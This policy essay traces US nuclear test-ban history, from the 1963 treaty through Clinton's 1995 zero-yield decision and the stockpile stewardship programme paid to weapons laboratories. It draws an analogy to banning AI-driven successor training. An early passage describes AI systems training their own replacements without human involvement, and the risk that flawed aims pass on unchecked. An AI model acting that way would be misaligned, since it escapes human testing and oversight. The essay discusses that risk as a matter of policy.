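# Stockpile stewardship as the price of a nuclear test ban, and what it suggests for bans on AI-driven successor training

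## What nuclear tests were for, and who could block a ban

Stockpile stewardship is the US programme for keeping nuclear weapons safe and reliable without nuclear test explosions. President Clinton set it up in 1993, a year after the last American test. It grew alongside the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions and which the United States has signed but never ratified. The three laboratories that had designed the country's weapons accepted the ban. In the same years the government gave them money for faster computers, a giant laser and new plutonium experiments.

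Stockpile stewardship raises the question of whether a government that bans an activity must pay for a substitute to win the consent of those who did it. Some people regard stewardship as a technical necessity, since somebody had to vouch for the weapons without exploding them. Others regard it as a political payment to institutions that could have blocked the treaty. It is hard to judge between these views without knowing what the tests were for. Checking on old weapons was a very small part of their purpose.

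A similar question arises over proposals to ban AI-driven successor training, the use of AI systems to design and train more capable ones. In a mild form, engineers have one model write some of the code for training the next. In the extreme form, a model chooses and runs the experiments and trains its own replacement with no human involvement, and the replacement then does the same. People who want a ban worry that if each generation shortens the wait for the next, capabilities could grow faster than anyone can test the systems or write rules for them. They also worry that a flaw in one system's aims could pass to its successor through work that no person had checked, or perhaps could have understood.

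### How a two-stage weapon works

A modern American nuclear weapon contains two bombs, and the first sets off the second. The first, the primary, is a hollow shell of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, called the pit, surrounded by high explosive. When it detonates, the explosive crushes the pit into a critical mass, in which each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split more nuclei. This splitting, called fission, soon stops because the energy it releases blows the pit apart.

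Designers want as many nuclei as possible to split before that happens, so they put tritium and deuterium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, in the hollow of the pit. The heat of fission makes these gases fuse, which releases fast neutrons that split more plutonium. Designers call this boosting. X-rays from the boosted primary then compress and heat the secondary, the fusion stage, which releases a huge amount of energy. Neutrons from the secondary also split uranium in the weapon's casing, adding a good deal more energy.

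The weak point is the primary. Mosher (1997) explained why in *Preserving the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Under a Comprehensive Test Ban*, a paper for the Congressional Budget Office. Designers wanted small, light warheads, so they used less plutonium and relied on the boost gas. If too much plutonium mixes with the gas during the implosion, the primary may be too weak to ignite the secondary. A weapon built to yield several hundred kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT) could then yield less than one.

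For most of the testing era, crews lowered the device down a deep shaft in the Nevada desert under a rack of instruments, sealed the hole and fired it. Designers then compared the measured yield with the yield they had predicted. The test showed whether the whole chain of events worked together, which no other experiment could do. It didn't fully explain the result, but designers mostly didn't need it to. As Mosher pointed out, they could leave parts of the physics poorly understood because a test would settle whether the bomb worked. Their computer models used only one or two dimensions, treating a sphere as a circle.

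A typical warhead has about 6,000 components, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002), but a ban on nuclear explosions restricts testing only of the nuclear subsystem, meaning the primary, the secondary and their associated parts. Engineers can still test the radars, fuzes and firing circuits as often as they like.

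### What the tests were for

The United States conducted 1,054 tests between July 1945 and September 1992. Some involved several devices at once, so the number of detonations is higher, at 1,149. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) sorts them by main purpose:

| Main purpose | Detonations |
|---|---|
| Weapons related (gathering data on nuclear devices) | 890 |
| Weapons effects | 100 |
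| Safety experiments | 88 |
| Plowshare (peaceful uses of explosions) | 36 |
| Joint tests with the United Kingdom | 28 |
| Vela Uniform (research on detecting tests) | 7 |

The effects tests exposed military equipment to a real nuclear burst. In the Diamond Sculls test of July 1972, radiation from a device inside a Nevada mesa travelled 2,000 feet down a tapering pipe to test chambers 27 feet across, and fast-closing doors then shut out the debris. The safety experiments dealt with accidents in which a fire or crash sets off the high explosive at a single point. The chance of such an accident producing a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. Every primary in the stockpile had already met that standard by the time of the Academy's study, so little of this testing remained to be done.

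The "weapons related" row, more than three-quarters of the total, combines several activities that should be considered separately when assessing a ban. Most of these tests were for new designs. Some explored ideas that were later dropped, and only a small fraction of the warhead designs the laboratories tested were identical to those that entered the stockpile.

Other tests checked newly built weapons. In the last decade of testing, the laboratories exploded one stockpile weapon a year in what they called stockpile confidence tests. All but two of these tests used units fresh from production rather than weapons that had aged in storage, so the National Academy of Sciences thought "production verification" was a more accurate label.

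The department's table has no row for tests that investigated defects, so any such tests are counted somewhere among the 890. Mosher reported that scientists rarely used an underground test to find out how a defect affected a weapon's performance or reliability, and that the vast majority of tests were for developing new designs and showing that newly manufactured weapons worked.

The laboratories also tested too few weapons to measure reliability directly. Showing with 95% confidence that a design works at least 95 times in 100 takes 59 successful tests in a row for each design (0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05). The laboratories tested one stockpile weapon a year across all designs, and relied instead on taking weapons apart and inspecting them.

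The weapons designers disagreed. In *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*, Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987) of the Livermore laboratory wrote that a third of all designs placed in the stockpile since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems. In three-quarters of those cases, a nuclear test had revealed the problem.

This claim and Mosher's can both be true, because Mosher was talking about the share of tests, while Miller and colleagues were talking about the share of designs. Twenty defect tests would be only 2% of a thousand tests but could still involve a third of the designs.

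The main disagreement is over whether those tests were necessary. Ray Kidder, another Livermore physicist, reviewed the 14 problem designs that opponents of a ban cited most often. His study, *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons*, found that high confidence in the existing stockpile was justified despite those problems. The National Academy of Sciences later agreed. It concluded that almost all the problems either could be corrected without a nuclear test or came from too little testing during development, and that all the failures had appeared within three years of a weapon's entry into the stockpile.

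Miller and colleagues answered part of this. They argued that no weapon is ever "thoroughly tested", because nobody can afford to test it under every condition, and that each of the troubled designs had looked adequately tested when it entered service. They listed ageing among the causes of the problems. They also cited two warheads, the W68 and W84, whose yields fell short of what experienced designers had predicted from the production specifications, and the designers could not explain the shortfall even afterwards.

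The Academy seems to have the stronger argument about old weapons. The W68 and W84 surprises involved recently manufactured weapons, so they are weak evidence about what happens to a sound weapon after thirty years in storage. They count more against plans to maintain an arsenal by rebuilding its parts, because the W68 in question had itself been remanufactured.

Old weapons gave little trouble partly because there were few of them. During the Cold War a weapon rarely stayed in the stockpile for more than 20 years before a newer type, which needed tests, replaced it. Design testing therefore kept the arsenal young, although nobody listed that as a purpose. Once new designs stop, the existing weapons have to last indefinitely. Scientists had little experience with such long lifetimes, because no one had produced plutonium in quantity before the mid-1940s. Mosher compared the job to maintaining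 a fleet of cars for decades without starting an engine, while promising that the whole fleet would run on demand.

Scientists might be able to judge whether a change in an ageing part matters by inspecting it and using better computer models. These methods cannot give the military the same confidence in a wholly new design, and the Academy's panel accepted this as a real constraint of the treaty. Clinton had already told the Department of Energy not to develop new designs but to keep the ability to do so. The ban therefore ended the main use of testing, which was to develop new designs, and the research programme went mostly towards checking ageing weapons, which tests had seldom been used for.

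### The laboratories and their standing

Testing also produced people who could judge a weapon. Miller and colleagues conceded that the laboratories had fixed most stockpile problems without a nuclear test, but said this was possible only because the designers had years of test experience. They expected the designers' judgement to decay without tests, perhaps in as little as three to five years, and cited the moratorium of 1958 to 1961 as evidence. The Academy agreed that keeping good people would be difficult, but blamed this more on the lack of new weapons to design than on the lack of tests.

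These people worked at three laboratories. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, dates from the wartime project that built the first bomb. The government founded Livermore, in California, in 1952 as a rival, so that competition would produce better weapons and each laboratory could review the other's designs. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear parts of the weapons, and Sandia, based in Albuquerque, is responsible for the many other components.

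The directors of the laboratories had a near monopoly on informed opinion, though no legal veto over a test ban. The data were secret, and by the designers' own account the work was "largely an empirical science" that rested on personal judgement. In 1987, for example, six members of Congress wanted to know whether reliability required testing, and they wrote to Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, asking for the services of Kidder, who worked there. Batzel agreed and also had George Miller, one of his associate directors, write a separate report, so Congress got both opinions from the same laboratory.

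A president needs that opinion because the Department of Energy must certify to him that the weapons will work, and the department relies on the laboratories to know. The Senate needs it because a treaty requires the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, and few senators are qualified to overrule a laboratory director on the physics of a primary. If all 100 vote, 34 can block a treaty. The military had similar leverage. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support for the 1963 treaty conditional on four safeguards, including maintaining the weapons laboratories.

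The directors were judging whether the country could do without tests while running the institutions that a ban would hurt and a substitute programme would help. This doesn't make their advice wrong, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether it reflected expertise or self-interest.

Congress later wrote the directors' role into law. Under an act for fiscal year 2003, the three directors and the head of US Strategic Command, which would use the weapons in a war, must assess the stockpile every year for the president and Congress. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, they must report whether underground tests are necessary or might help, which tests, and why other options would not work. Each director must also have a "red team", including experts from the other laboratories, to challenge the findings. Sandia Lab News (2025) described three independent teams working on that laboratory's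 latest annual assessment.

### The limits on testing, 1963 to 1996

Governments restricted testing in stages, and until the 1990s each stage left the laboratories a way to carry on.

- **1963.** The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Fallout was the main worry. Testing moved underground, and the United States went on to conduct some 800 underground tests in Nevada.
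- **1974.** The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the Hiroshima bomb. It came into force only in 1990, though both superpowers generally kept to it before then.
- **1992.** Congress imposed a moratorium and barred underground tests after September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. The law left room for up to 18 tests in the meantime, but neither President Bush nor President Clinton used it.
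- **1996.** Clinton signed the CTBT. The United States reads it as a zero-yield ban, under which no experiment may produce a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction.

The CTBT is still not in force because it lacks ratification by nine of the 44 named states it requires, including the United States, China and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023 (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*, 2025). The 1992 law no longer bars American tests either, because its prohibition lapsed when other countries tested after 1996. American restraint now depends on each president choosing to continue it. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026).

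## Two earlier attempts: the 1963 treaty and the talks of 1977 to 1980

Kennedy and Carter both wanted a treaty banning all nuclear tests. Kennedy settled for a partial ban in 1963, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 after he promised strong laboratories and a vigorous underground test programme. Carter tried for a complete ban against the advice of the laboratory directors, and left office without a treaty. The details of these attempts support a weaker claim than that a ban succeeds only when the laboratories get something in exchange.

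### The four safeguards of 1963

The Moscow talks of July 1963 first sought a complete ban, but the negotiators could not agree on how to monitor underground tests, according to the Congressional Research Service. They therefore banned only the tests they could detect with confidence, which excluded underground ones.

In their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, dated 12 August 1963, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff judged that the Soviet Union was ahead in very large weapons and that the treaty would stop the United States from catching up. The Soviets could still use underground tests to catch up in small weapons, where the Americans probably led. The chiefs supported the treaty anyway, because it might divide the Soviet Union from China and slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Their most serious reservation was the political risk of "euphoria in the West", after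 which nobody would want to keep paying for defence.

They asked for four safeguards, meaning steps the United States would take on its own to offset the treaty's risks. Officials described the first of these steps to Congress at a closed hearing three weeks after the treaty took effect. The transcript, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *AEC Supplemental Authorizing Legislation, Fiscal Year 1964* (1963), contains these plans and figures:

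| Safeguard | First steps |
|---|---|
| An "aggressive" and continuing programme of underground tests | 1964 budget raised from $88.0 million to $130.6 million |
| Modern laboratories that attract and keep good scientists | 12 building projects costing $17.9 million |
| Readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly | 1964 budget raised from $6.0 million to $73.2 million |
| Better detection of violations and of foreign nuclear work | Additions to the detection network, with the details kept secret |

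The total testing budget more than doubled, and most of the increase went on readiness for tests that the treaty prohibited. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the laboratories, planned to spend $121 million over 20 months on instruments, aircraft, rockets and a base at Johnston Island in the Pacific. It wanted to be able to carry out the first atmospheric test within two to six months of an order, depending on the type of test. Craig Hosmer, a congressman on the committee, thought the safeguards would eventually need about $1 billion in capital and another $250 million a year.

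The buildings were cheap by comparison. They included a $255,000 extension to Livermore's cafeteria and an occupational health laboratory at Los Alamos, which the government's budget office had previously struck out. Hosmer asked why weapons work suddenly justified the laboratory. General Betts, who oversaw the commission's military work, replied that the country had decided to improve the buildings so that the staff could see that "weapons work is still important". When Hosmer asked whether the point was to give top scientists "eyeball evidence" that something was going on, Betts said, "Partly."

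The buildings were still useful. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, said the health group, which protected staff from toxic gases as well as radiation, had been short of space for years. But a treaty got the project moving after ordinary budgeting had failed, and the general in charge admitted that morale was part of the reason.

### Why the bargain was easy

The laboratories could accept the 1963 treaty because it let them keep testing nuclear weapons underground. They could no longer test the largest designs at full power or make some measurements of a burst's effects in the open air. But Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, told senators that smaller underground tests could check designs of ten megatons or more.

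In return they got a larger underground programme. The commission added tests to its 1964 plan (the published transcript omits how many) and prepared to fire bigger devices under Pahute Mesa, elsewhere at the Nevada site. After 1963, tests averaged more than two a month until 1992. In 1971 a Pentagon official said this programme had made possible the warheads of the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, concludes that the treaty helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests "a routine event".

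The government did not keep all four promises equally well. President Ford reduced the readiness requirement to a "basic capability" in 1976, and Congress prohibited spending on it in 1993. Most of the new money in 1964 therefore went to a capability that nobody used. The military's ratings also slipped, and by 1977 the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered support for underground testing and for the laboratories only "marginally adequate", according to their *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980). The treaty survived this neglect, though perhaps only because testing continued.

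### What the directors told Carter

Carter wanted to end underground testing too. Formal talks with the Soviet Union and Britain began in October 1977, and within months his officials were arguing over how much testing a comprehensive ban could allow.

Early in 1978 Defense Secretary Brown told the White House, in *Memorandum from Secretary of Defense Brown*, that he knew of no way to keep the weapons highly reliable without some nuclear tests. He expected confidence in them to stay high at first under a true zero-yield ban, then to fall faster and faster. Factories might be unable to copy old warheads exactly, because some materials and processes were no longer available or legal. His alternatives included a quota of two to five tests a year, a phase-out lasting perhaps ten years, and permission for small experiments. One combined plan allowed five tests a year of up to 15 kilotons for five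 years, then only experiments below one kiloton.

Brown conceded that the smallest experiments would do nothing directly for reliability. They were valuable because they would help keep experts at the laboratories. Brown noted that the Soviet Union did not have this problem because it could assign people to the work.

On 2 May the Special Coordination Committee, the cabinet-level group that handled the issue, discussed a treaty that would expire after three or five years. The Energy Department and the Joint Chiefs wanted experiments of three to five kilotons. The chiefs opposed the ban outright, partly because the laboratory directors had said they could not maintain adequate confidence in the weapons without testing. Later that month, Carter chose a five-year term and ruled out tests at the kiloton level.

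Energy Secretary James Schlesinger then arranged for Harold Agnew of Los Alamos and Roger Batzel of Livermore to meet the president for almost two hours. In *Harold Agnew Speaks Out*, an interview in his laboratory's magazine, Los Alamos Science, Agnew later said there was no question that "Roger and I turned Carter around". Agnew had an interest in telling the story this way, and he overstated the result, since the talks continued for two more years. But the American position did move closer to the directors' view. That summer the National Security Council's *Draft Presidential Directive/NSC* cut the proposed term to three years and called for Carter to announce an intention to resume testing afterwards, unless a "vigorous safeguards program" and further studies showed that this was unnecessary.

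The best evidence of what the directors wanted is a covering note from July. In *Memorandum From Secretary of Energy Schlesinger*, Schlesinger (1978) forwarded their comments and summarized the position. The State Department's published collection leaves out the comments themselves. A three-year treaty was clearly better than a longer one because it would delay the loss of design skill, but "it will be difficult to motivate good people to stay". The government would have to show that it meant to resume testing, and provide the money to restart it. Schlesinger was much less worried about the weapons themselves. He expected a "limited" penalty for safety and reliability, and a low probability of a defect in a critical weapon.

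This is rather different from saying that the arsenal would decay without tests. By Schlesinger's account, the more certain loss was of people.

### What Carter offered, and what else went wrong

Carter offered the laboratories a short treaty term and a promise to resume testing. Officials also worked on a plan of safeguards and considered allowing experiments ranging from a few pounds to a few hundred tons of explosive energy. By September 1979 the limit in the American position was 100 pounds. But the published summaries of the 1978 meetings include no budget for the safeguards and nothing like the building programme of 1963.

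The concessions also damaged the treaty. Carter wanted it mainly to discourage other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, and the State Department worried that a three-year ban with a declared plan to resume testing would look half-hearted. In September 1978 the Joint Chiefs, who had pressed for assured resumption, used the same point against the treaty. They questioned whether a ban of three to five years with an announced option to resume could restrain anyone.

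A real offer of money came at the very end. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*, Brzezinski and Press explained that the laboratories would raise their rate from 10 to 12 tests a year to about 20, concentrating on work that would prepare them for a ban. They would test warheads from the production line, document designs more thoroughly and try to understand boosting better. The extra cost was just under $50 million in fiscal 1981 and about $100 million in 1982. The laboratories' first draft of the plan paid too little attention to preparing for a ban, so a White House panel had it revised, and the final version required them to be ready to stop testing. Carter approved it, and the directive went out on 12 November 1980, eight days after he lost the election.

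By then the talks had other problems. At long range, a small underground explosion is hard to tell from an earthquake, so the United States wanted its own seismic stations inside the Soviet Union. The number of stations under discussion fell from 20 in January 1978 to between 12 and 15 that June, and to 10 by 1979. The Joint Chiefs of Staff said in June 1978 that the proposed network would leave a zero-yield ban essentially unverifiable. They recognised that the president's other advisers had overruled them. In the spring of 1980 officials were still arguing over who would pay for stations in British territories and whether to send equipment to the Soviet Union, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

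Ratification of a test ban looked doubtful even before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Kincade, in *Banning nuclear tests*, blamed the Carter administration's "cold feet" on fears about the Senate, lobbying by opponents of arms control, doubts among scientists, and a shift in the debate from verification to reliability. After the invasion, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range missiles and bombers that he had already signed, and the same senators were unlikely to approve a test ban. The Geneva talks continued into 1980, but Ronald Reagan did not resume them after he took office.

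### Kidder's answer

Some scientists rejected the reliability argument at the time. In June 1978 the Federation of American Scientists, which campaigned for arms control, called it "most misleading" and said that the laboratories had done little reliability testing and needed little. The laboratories could dismiss this as the view of outsiders, but that was harder with Ray Kidder, who worked at Livermore and made the case in October 1987.

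Kidder's review of the troubled designs defended the reliability of the existing weapons and concluded that the designs were robust enough for factories to rebuild without a proof test. If so, Brown had been too pessimistic about copying old warheads. The rebuilt W68, which had an unexplained shortfall in yield, is a difficult case for that conclusion. One such surprise is a reason to copy carefully and keep good records, but it is a weak argument for testing every year, given how seldom the laboratories had used tests to investigate defects.

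Kidder's argument is weaker against the other complaint of 1978, that good designers would leave, because a weapon can stay sound while the people who understand it retire. Critics of the programme that followed in the 1990s treated this concern as an admission that the weapons themselves were not the problem. The Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation, wrote in 1997 that the real problem for the laboratories was "how to maintain scientists, not weapons", and that the country needed far fewer scientists. Someone who accepts Kidder's view of the weapons can still think the scientists are worth paying for, but then has to say how many are needed and what work they should do.

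### Does a ban without a substitute fail?

The 1963 treaty is weak evidence that a substitute makes a ban acceptable, because the laboratories continued testing underground and did not receive a substitute. A comparable ban on AI-driven successor training would let developers continue it at a different site. The case does show that promises can gain the support of institutions that dislike a treaty, since the Joint Chiefs made their support conditional on safeguards and Kennedy's written assurances won over the Senate's Republican leader, Everett Dirksen.

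The Carter talks fit the claim better, but too many things went wrong at once to isolate the effect of the laboratories' opposition. The laboratories objected, and the government had no funded programme to offer them. The two sides also hadn't settled verification, relations with Moscow collapsed, and Carter lost the election. No treaty ever reached the Senate, so nobody can say how many votes a good offer to the laboratories would have changed. The directors' opposition probably helped to shorten the proposed ban and delay it until other events ended the talks, but the evidence doesn't establish that it was the reason the treaty failed.

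Also, a research programme might not have satisfied the military in the 1970s. In December 1977 a Pentagon draft suggested that new technology might one day solve the reliability problem without tests. The Joint Chiefs objected that the country should not stake a test ban on "speculation as to future enhanced technological capabilities". Their successors accepted nearly that in 1995, when computers were far better and the Soviet Union no longer existed.

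## The 1995 decision: zero yield alongside a funded programme

By the autumn of 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed, Moscow had not tested for two years, and Congress was ready to stop American tests whether or not the president agreed. This left the laboratories in a weaker position than in 1978, when their directors had advised a president who could still drop the idea of a ban. A ban was now likely, and the directors were mostly arguing over which small experiments it would permit and how much money would come with it.

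### The law of 1992

Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell sponsored the amendment that stopped the tests. President Bush threatened to veto it, but the sponsors had attached it to a spending bill that contained money for Texas, his home state. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), he signed the bill reluctantly on 2 October 1992 because Congress had the votes to override him.

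The law halted tests for nine months. It then allowed 15, of which up to three could be British, according to Frank von Hippel's *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019). The figure of 18 apparently counts the British tests separately. The conditions mattered more than the number. A safety test had to involve adding a specific safety feature to an existing warhead, and a reliability test required the president to certify to Congress that it was vital to national security.

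The laboratories had little that met these conditions. The only new safety feature they proposed was a less sensitive explosive for submarine missile warheads, and the Navy had already refused it. The explosive would have made the warheads bigger and heavier, shortening the missiles' range. The laboratories also didn't seem to have a specific worry about any weapon's reliability.

### O'Leary's question

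In the spring of 1993 Hazel O'Leary, Clinton's new energy secretary, received a request to approve all 15 tests: six for Livermore, six for Los Alamos and three for Britain. O'Leary, a lawyer and former utility executive with no background in nuclear weapons, astonished her staff by asking to hear the arguments first.

The three laboratory directors and several outsiders attended the meeting. Von Hippel, a Princeton professor who opposed testing, and Ray Kidder both doubted the technical case for the tests. Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist who had advised the government on nuclear weapons for decades, favoured testing because he thought the directors would not support a treaty in the Senate unless they got their tests first. James Schlesinger, who had forwarded the directors' objections to the White House in 1978, wanted to let Britain test and thought the United States might as well do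 the same.

O'Leary was still not convinced. Von Hippel remembers that Sandia's director, Al Narath, then told her in effect that the laboratories could agree with her if they got "as much funding for not testing" as they had been getting for testing. Von Hippel calls this the origin of stockpile stewardship.

This is the most direct evidence that the laboratories set conditions for their consent. But it is one man's recollection, published 26 years later, and he gives only the gist of the remark. Narath also ran the laboratory with the least to lose, since Sandia does not design the nuclear parts of weapons. The directors were in a weak bargaining position too. They could have appealed over O'Leary's head, but Clinton and large majorities in both houses of Congress favoured a ban.

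O'Leary told the National Security Council that safety and reliability did not require more tests. Von Hippel heard that the secretaries of defense and state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs disagreed with her, and that Clinton sided with her. On 3 July Clinton extended the moratorium until at least September 1994, provided that no other country tested. He accepted that more tests would bring some improvements in safety and reliability, but thought the harm to efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons would outweigh them.

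### A programme to replace the tests

Clinton also ordered the Energy Department to draw up safeguards to make up for the loss of testing. The job went to Victor Reis, who moved from the Pentagon that August to run the department's weapons programmes. Reis recalls in *The architect of stockpile stewardship* (Spivey, 2020) that he asked each laboratory for a senior weapons designer and a senior scientist, and told them they were unlikely to build or test any more weapons. One of Livermore's two was George Miller, who in 1987 had written the laboratory's case to Congress for continued testing.

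*The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) describes the team's plan. The team wanted to understand nuclear explosions well enough to find and correct faults in the weapons, and to tell a president if tests became necessary again. It recommended one large project for each laboratory: a giant laser for Livermore, an X-ray machine for Los Alamos that would photograph mock implosions, and a microelectronics complex for Sandia. Each laboratory would also get a fast computer. The team estimated the cost at $4 billion to $5 billion a year for ten years, about as much as the testing programme had cost.

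Siegfried Hecker, then the director of Los Alamos, later gave a less formal explanation for the three projects. He said Reis had realised that each laboratory needed "an anchor facility", like the big department store in a shopping mall (Gibson and Spivey, 2025, *Happy birthday, Victor Reis!*).

Clinton approved the plan on 3 November 1993 in a now-declassified directive, *U.S. Policy on Stockpile Stewardship Under an Extended Moratorium* (White House, 1993). China had tested a bomb a month earlier, so he had told the Energy Department to get ready to test in 1994. But he ordered stewardship to go ahead whether or not the United States tested again. The department also had to remain able to test within six months until fiscal 1996, and within two to three years after that.

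Congress wrote the programme into the defence act for fiscal 1994. Its purpose, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, was to preserve the country's "core intellectual and technical competencies" in nuclear weapons. The act's list of these skills began with weapons design and ended with reliability assessment and certification. In a 1978 note, Schlesinger had described the loss of skilled people as the more certain harm of a test ban, and Congress was now paying to prevent that loss.

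### How small a test?

In 1993 a "comprehensive" test ban could still allow small nuclear yields. American negotiators spent a year and a half in Geneva proposing to ban every test except hydronuclear experiments, which have a nuclear yield equivalent to less than four pounds of TNT. Los Alamos had conducted 35 of these during the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, and Livermore about 20.

In the spring of 1995 the directors met energy officials and military commanders at Strategic Command's headquarters in Omaha to compare what they could learn at different yields. Hecker described the meeting in 2001 in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Siegfried Hecker’s Interview*. The laboratories thought they could do most of what the existing weapons needed with one-kiloton tests, but less and less as the limit fell to 500 tons and then to 100. Los Alamos thought hydronuclear experiments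 were important, while Livermore was less interested. Most people at the meeting wanted a limit of a few hundred tons, but O'Leary did not.

The Defense Department eventually proposed 500 tons. Robert Bell, who handled the issue at the National Security Council, explained why in the White House's *Press Briefing by Special Assistant to the President for Defense Policy* (1995). All the agencies agreed that nobody would need tests once the stewardship programme was complete, in about ten years. The Pentagon worried that before then, inspectors might find a defect in an indispensable weapon so serious that engineers had to rework and rebuild the whole design. To trust the rebuilt weapon, the engineers would want to test the primary at least as far as boosting, which takes about 500 tons. The Pentagon wanted the treaty to permit such a test only in that situation.

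The Energy Department had meanwhile put the question to JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the government. Drell chaired the study, and its authors included four men with long careers at the weapons laboratories. Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995), in *Nuclear Testing*, judged each range of yields by what it would add to confidence in the weapons:

| Yield | What a test could show | The group's judgement |
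|---|---|---|
| Under 4 pounds | Whether a weapon is safe if its explosive goes off at one point | No need, now or expected |
| Up to 100 tons | Part of the fission stage before boosting | Partial and possibly misleading |
| About 500 tons | Ignition and early burning of the boost gas | Some value, but only if tests continue indefinitely |
| Above 10 kilotons | The primary at full yield and ignition of the secondary | Possibly necessary to certify the repair of a grave defect |

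The finding on 500 tons weakened the Pentagon's case most. A few years of tests at that yield would improve the theory of boosting, but they could not show whether a primary rebuilt 20 years later would work. The laboratories would have to test the rebuilt primaries to find out, so testing could never stop, and the treaty would limit yield instead of banning tests. A 500-ton test also might not be enough to prove the repair of a defect bad enough to need a nuclear test.

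Garwin, a physicist who co-wrote the study and had helped to design the first full-scale hydrogen bomb test, also pointed out in *The Maintenance of Nuclear Weapon Stockpiles Without Nuclear Explosion Testing* (1995) that nobody knew whether the early burning of the boost gas was a good guide to a primary's full yield. If the early burn was less sensitive to small changes than the full yield, a partial test would miss faults. If it was more sensitive, a good weapon might fail the test and prompt a redesign, which would need a full test.

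The group was much more positive about stewardship. It concluded that the United States needed a steady programme of inspection, research and remanufacture "whether or not sub-kiloton tests are permitted". It also recommended cheap ways to give the primaries more margin for error, such as adding boost gas or replacing it more often. The group thought the country could safely sign a permanent ban with these measures and the right to withdraw in an emergency.

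Some senators drew other conclusions, and on 4 August one of them read from the unreleased summary on the Senate floor to support $50 million for hydronuclear tests. Garwin, who thought the passage was out of context, reports that the Energy Department released the full summary later that day. The Senate kept the money anyway, according to the Congressional Record (1995). Republicans had won control of Congress the previous November, and the Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* calculated that Clinton was 23 votes short of the 67 he needed for a treaty.

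### The general's question

John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had not yet decided what to recommend. Reis suggested that he ask the laboratory directors face to face whether they could maintain the weapons without testing.

Hecker's interview contains the fullest account of what followed. Shalikashvili asked whether the directors absolutely had to test to keep the weapons safe and reliable. Hecker replied that he could not honestly say yes, but he also could not promise that they would stay so without tests. He believed that if the three directors had said they needed tests, Shalikashvili would have recommended testing, because the general could hardly have overruled them.

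They then discussed what a ban would require. Hecker explained that confidence in the weapons depended on the people who had designed and tested them, and that these people would retire or die. Stewardship would give them new tools to try while they could still judge the results. He thought this might keep confidence above an acceptable level, though never as high as testing had kept it.

Hecker also worried that a future director would find it very hard to tell a president, unprompted, that he had lost confidence in a weapon. Hecker and Reis both say that Shalikashvili suggested having someone ask the directors every year. A director would then be answering a routine question, which is easier than raising an alarm. This became the annual certification of the stockpile.

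Reis and Charles Curtis, the deputy energy secretary, called Hecker in the first week of August to tell him the decision was for zero yield. Hecker agreed to support it but asked them not to present him as an advocate of the treaty. He accepted the ban as a handicap the president had chosen for other reasons.

### The announcement of 11 August

France said on 10 August that it would accept a ban on all nuclear explosions after a last series of tests in the Pacific. Clinton announced the American decision the next day. Russia still wanted to allow tests with yields of tens of tons, and Bell thought other countries were very unlikely to agree to 500 tons.

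The Independent reported that Clinton had overruled his Pentagon advisers. Bell told reporters that nobody had been overruled and that all the national security agencies had recommended the decision. Both accounts may be fair. The Pentagon did not get its 500-ton clause, but it accepted a different solution to the same problem, and Bell had an obvious reason to stress the final agreement over the earlier argument.

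The United States also used stewardship in diplomacy. Bell said that it had offered to share computer simulations with France, and that this cooperation would help the French maintain their own weapons under a zero-yield treaty. The offer did not persuade President Chirac to cancel his tests.

Hecker thought a literal zero was impossible, because plutonium gives off neutrons even when it sits on a shelf and Livermore's planned laser was meant to produce tiny fusion explosions. In practice, zero yield means no self-sustaining chain reaction (Congressional Research Service, 2025), which rules out hydronuclear experiments. Clinton had therefore given up the experiments that his own negotiators had been defending, a week after the Senate debated funding them.

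### Safeguards A to F

Clinton made American entry into the treaty conditional on six safeguards. The Department of Energy (2015) reprints them as he later sent them to the Senate, in nearly identical wording. In brief, they are:

- **A.** A stewardship programme, with a broad range of continuing experiments, to keep confidence in the weapons high.
- **B.** Modern laboratories and research programmes that attract and keep good scientists.
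- **C.** The basic ability to resume testing if the treaty ceases to bind the United States.
- **D.** Research to improve the monitoring of the treaty.
- **E.** Better intelligence on nuclear arsenals and weapons programmes around the world.
- **F.** An understanding that the president would be prepared to withdraw if officials could no longer certify a critical type of weapon.

Safeguard B repeats almost word for word what the Joint Chiefs demanded in 1963. Safeguard A changed from an aggressive programme of underground tests in 1963 to stewardship in 1995.

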